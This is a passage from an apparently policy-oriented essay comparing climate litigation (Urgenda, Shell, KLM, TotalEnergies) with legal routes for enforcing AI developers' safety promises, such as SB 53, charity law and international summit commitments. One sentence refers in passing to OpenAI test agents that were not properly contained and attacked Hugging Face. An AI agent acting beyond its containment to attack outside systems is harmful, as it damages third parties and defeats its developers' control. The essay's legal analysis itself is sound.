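A similar case about AI would be much harder. The Bletchley Declaration would be useful evidence that a government knew about the risk, but it contains no figure or threshold that a judge could use to work out a country's minimum share. Scientists also agree less about the danger from AI than about the danger from greenhouse gases.

Another problem is that most leading developers are in the United States and China, which are not bound by the European Convention. The US Constitution mostly limits what the government may do to people. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't oblige a state to protect people from one another. Some state constitutions grant broader rights, and young people in Montana won a climate case in 2023 by relying on their constitution's right to a "clean and healthful environment".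 No comparable right to safe AI exists. A European court could order its own government to regulate AI, but could not order the US or Chinese government to do so.

### Shell had a duty but no target

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell in 2019 together with other groups, trying to extend the reasoning in *Urgenda* to a company. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its group's emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The appeal court overturned the order on 12 November 2024 (Taylor Wessing, *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift*, 2024).

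Milieudefensie could sue because Dutch law lets a foundation bring a claim on behalf of people whose interests are similar enough to combine. The courts accepted a claim for the residents of the Netherlands, but the district court rejected one for the whole world's population. A group of AI campaigners might therefore find it easier to bring a case in the Netherlands than under California's charity law, though probably not on behalf of everyone in the world.

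In *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal agreed with the campaigners that Shell had a legal duty to limit its emissions. The duty came from an unwritten standard of care in Dutch law, which the judges interpreted in light of human rights and two sets of international guidelines on responsible business. The guidelines are not binding, but Shell had endorsed both. The judges also considered how much Shell had contributed to climate change and how much it could do about it. They rejected Shell's argument that only legislators could decide such matters.

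Milieudefensie still lost. Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains that the campaigners needed to show both a specific obligation to cut emissions by 45% and a danger that Shell would breach it. For emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys, they could not show that danger. Shell had pledged to halve those emissions from 2016 levels by 2030, more than Milieudefensie was asking for, and had already cut them by 31%. Milieudefensie objected that Shell had changed its targets before, but the judges did not think this made a breach likely.

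Shell's voluntary pledge thus helped it in court. An AI developer could likewise cite a good safety framework to argue that a judge need not order what the company is already doing. But the developer would need a record of following the framework, and it would lose this defence if it announced that it was abandoning the relevant promise.

The rest of the claim concerned emissions by Shell's suppliers and customers, mainly from burning the fuel it sells. The judges accepted that the world needed to cut emissions by 45%, but not that every company had to make the same cut. If Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, Shell's emissions go up while the world's may go down. The judges found no scientific agreement on a percentage for Shell, so they refused to choose one. According to Shell's own account in *Climate Case* (2026), the judges also thought an order would be ineffective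 because other companies would take over Shell's sales.

The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Roger Cox, a lawyer for Milieudefensie, argued that the appeal court had used a broad standard to establish the duty and then a much narrower one to decide what it required (Milieudefensie, 2026). He has a point, because a duty is of little use if it requires nothing specific. But *Urgenda* depended on wide agreement about a figure for emissions cuts, and to accept his argument the court would have to explain why it does not need such agreement here.

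Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the court would consider no new evidence and should rule in early 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) puts the likely judgment in the second or third quarter of that year. Milieudefensie has announced a second lawsuit, to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields. Shell complains that this repeats arguments the appeal court dismissed, but the court left the question of new fields open, writing only that Shell's plans "may be at odds" with its duty.

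Nollkaemper, in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, warned against reading the 2024 judgment as proof that companies have no duty to reduce emissions. Courts elsewhere disagree about how far such duties go. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that it had no role in setting climate duties for BMW and Mercedes-Benz, according to Chambers. A month later a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce, as Sarliève (2026) reported in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* The claimants relied on a 2017 French law that requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm. That law is closer to SB 53 than to an unwritten duty of care.

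### KLM and misleading claims

FossielVrij NL, one of Milieudefensie's partners in the Shell case, also sued the Dutch airline KLM over its advertising. It had to prove only that KLM was misleading its customers, not how much KLM should reduce its emissions. In March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that 15 of the 19 environmental claims it examined were misleading and unlawful. Some were too vague, while others overstated how much alternative fuels and tree planting reduce the harm from flying.

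The victory changed little beyond KLM's advertising. The airline had already stopped using the claims, so the court did not ban them or order a correction. KLM could keep advertising flights without warning customers that flying is not sustainable, as long as its future claims were honest and concrete. No later ruling appears to have changed this.

An AI developer that lost a case like this could also respond by editing its website. A deception claim leads most naturally to an order to stop deceiving people, so campaigners who want safer testing will usually need another legal basis, such as SB 53 or the nuisance claim in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

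The climate cases suggest that the type of defendant matters less than the law and evidence available. Urgenda, suing the Dutch state, could rely on a binding human right and a widely accepted figure for emissions cuts. Milieudefensie, suing Shell, could point to a duty to cut emissions but had no such figure. FossielVrij, suing KLM, had a consumer law and a list of the airline's exact statements. AI campaigners currently have more to rely on against companies, mainly because states have promised so little about AI.

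### The limits of going company by company

Most of the enforcement described so far depends on a few elected officials, above all the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose successors may have other priorities. By contrast, Dutch campaigners did not need an official's permission to sue their government or Shell.

This kind of enforcement also mainly reaches American companies. California can in principle apply SB 53 to a large foreign developer that does business there, but it would struggle to get documents or a fine from a company with few staff or assets in America. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, signed the company commitments at Seoul but was still missing from METR's list of published safety frameworks in December 2025. It has also signed the Global Call. Campaigners can point out the inconsistency, but no attorney general supervises Z.ai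 as California's supervises OpenAI.

Enforcing promises is also hardest on the companies that promised most. OpenAI faced two state reviews because it began as a charity, while Meta has no charitable purpose to enforce. This is fair to OpenAI, which received donations and trust in return for its promises, but promises are a poor guide to which company most needs supervision. A new developer with dangerous models and no published principles might avoid almost all enforcement unless a general law covered it.

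Even several successful cases would not produce one rule for all AI developers. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first on safety, Anthropic relies on a trust to choose most of its directors, and each company sets its own risk thresholds. If a court made OpenAI delay a model, a rival could release a similar one the next week.

The Dutch courts treated the behavior of others differently for states and companies. In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court did not accept other countries' emissions as an excuse for the government, because every country could then make the same excuse. In the Shell case, according to Shell, the appeal court did treat competitors' likely response as a reason against issuing an order.

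For AI, the strength of the objection depends on the type of danger. Stopping one developer from rushing to build more powerful systems may achieve little if its competitors carry on. But if a court makes OpenAI contain its test agents properly, those agents can't attack Hugging Face again, whatever Google or Anthropic does. So action against a single company makes most sense for harms caused by that company's own systems.

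### Can company cases lead to general rules?

Supporters of the company route reply that lawsuits and settlements can provide evidence, wording and precedents for rules that apply to everyone.

Legal action can produce useful evidence. Musk's lawsuit and California's investigation both revealed things about OpenAI's safety practices that legislators would have had trouble learning from a company's blog, even if the lawyers were mainly trying to win their cases.

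The argument about wording is even stronger. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and California then made large developers publish and follow them. The Global Call's organisers want to continue this process by turning company thresholds into shared international limits. They quote OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

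That example also shows the danger of copying companies' promises into law. OpenAI left the commitment out of the separate framework it wrote to comply with California's law. Legislators who copy a developer's language may also copy its exceptions, and thresholds that suit one company may be too lenient for others. The organisers acknowledge that governments would have to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions.

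Precedent is the weakest part of the reply. Musk's case set no precedent on charitable trusts, and even a clear victory in California would not bind a court in London or Beijing. The Shell case shows that a plaintiff can lose and still establish a useful principle, but the German court's refusal shows how easily judges in another country can reject it.

Campaigners could also follow *Urgenda* and try to get a precise standard into the summit texts, such as a rule that no developer may train a model above a defined level of capability until independent evaluators have confirmed its safeguards. Governments would probably call the standard voluntary at first, as they did with the 25–40% target. If they repeated it at summit after summit and scientists broadly supported it, a European court might eventually treat it as the minimum that human rights law requires. The climate target took 12 years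 to get from the scientists' report to the Supreme Court's judgment, so campaigners worried about the next few years of AI would still have good reason to press for legislation and take individual companies to court.
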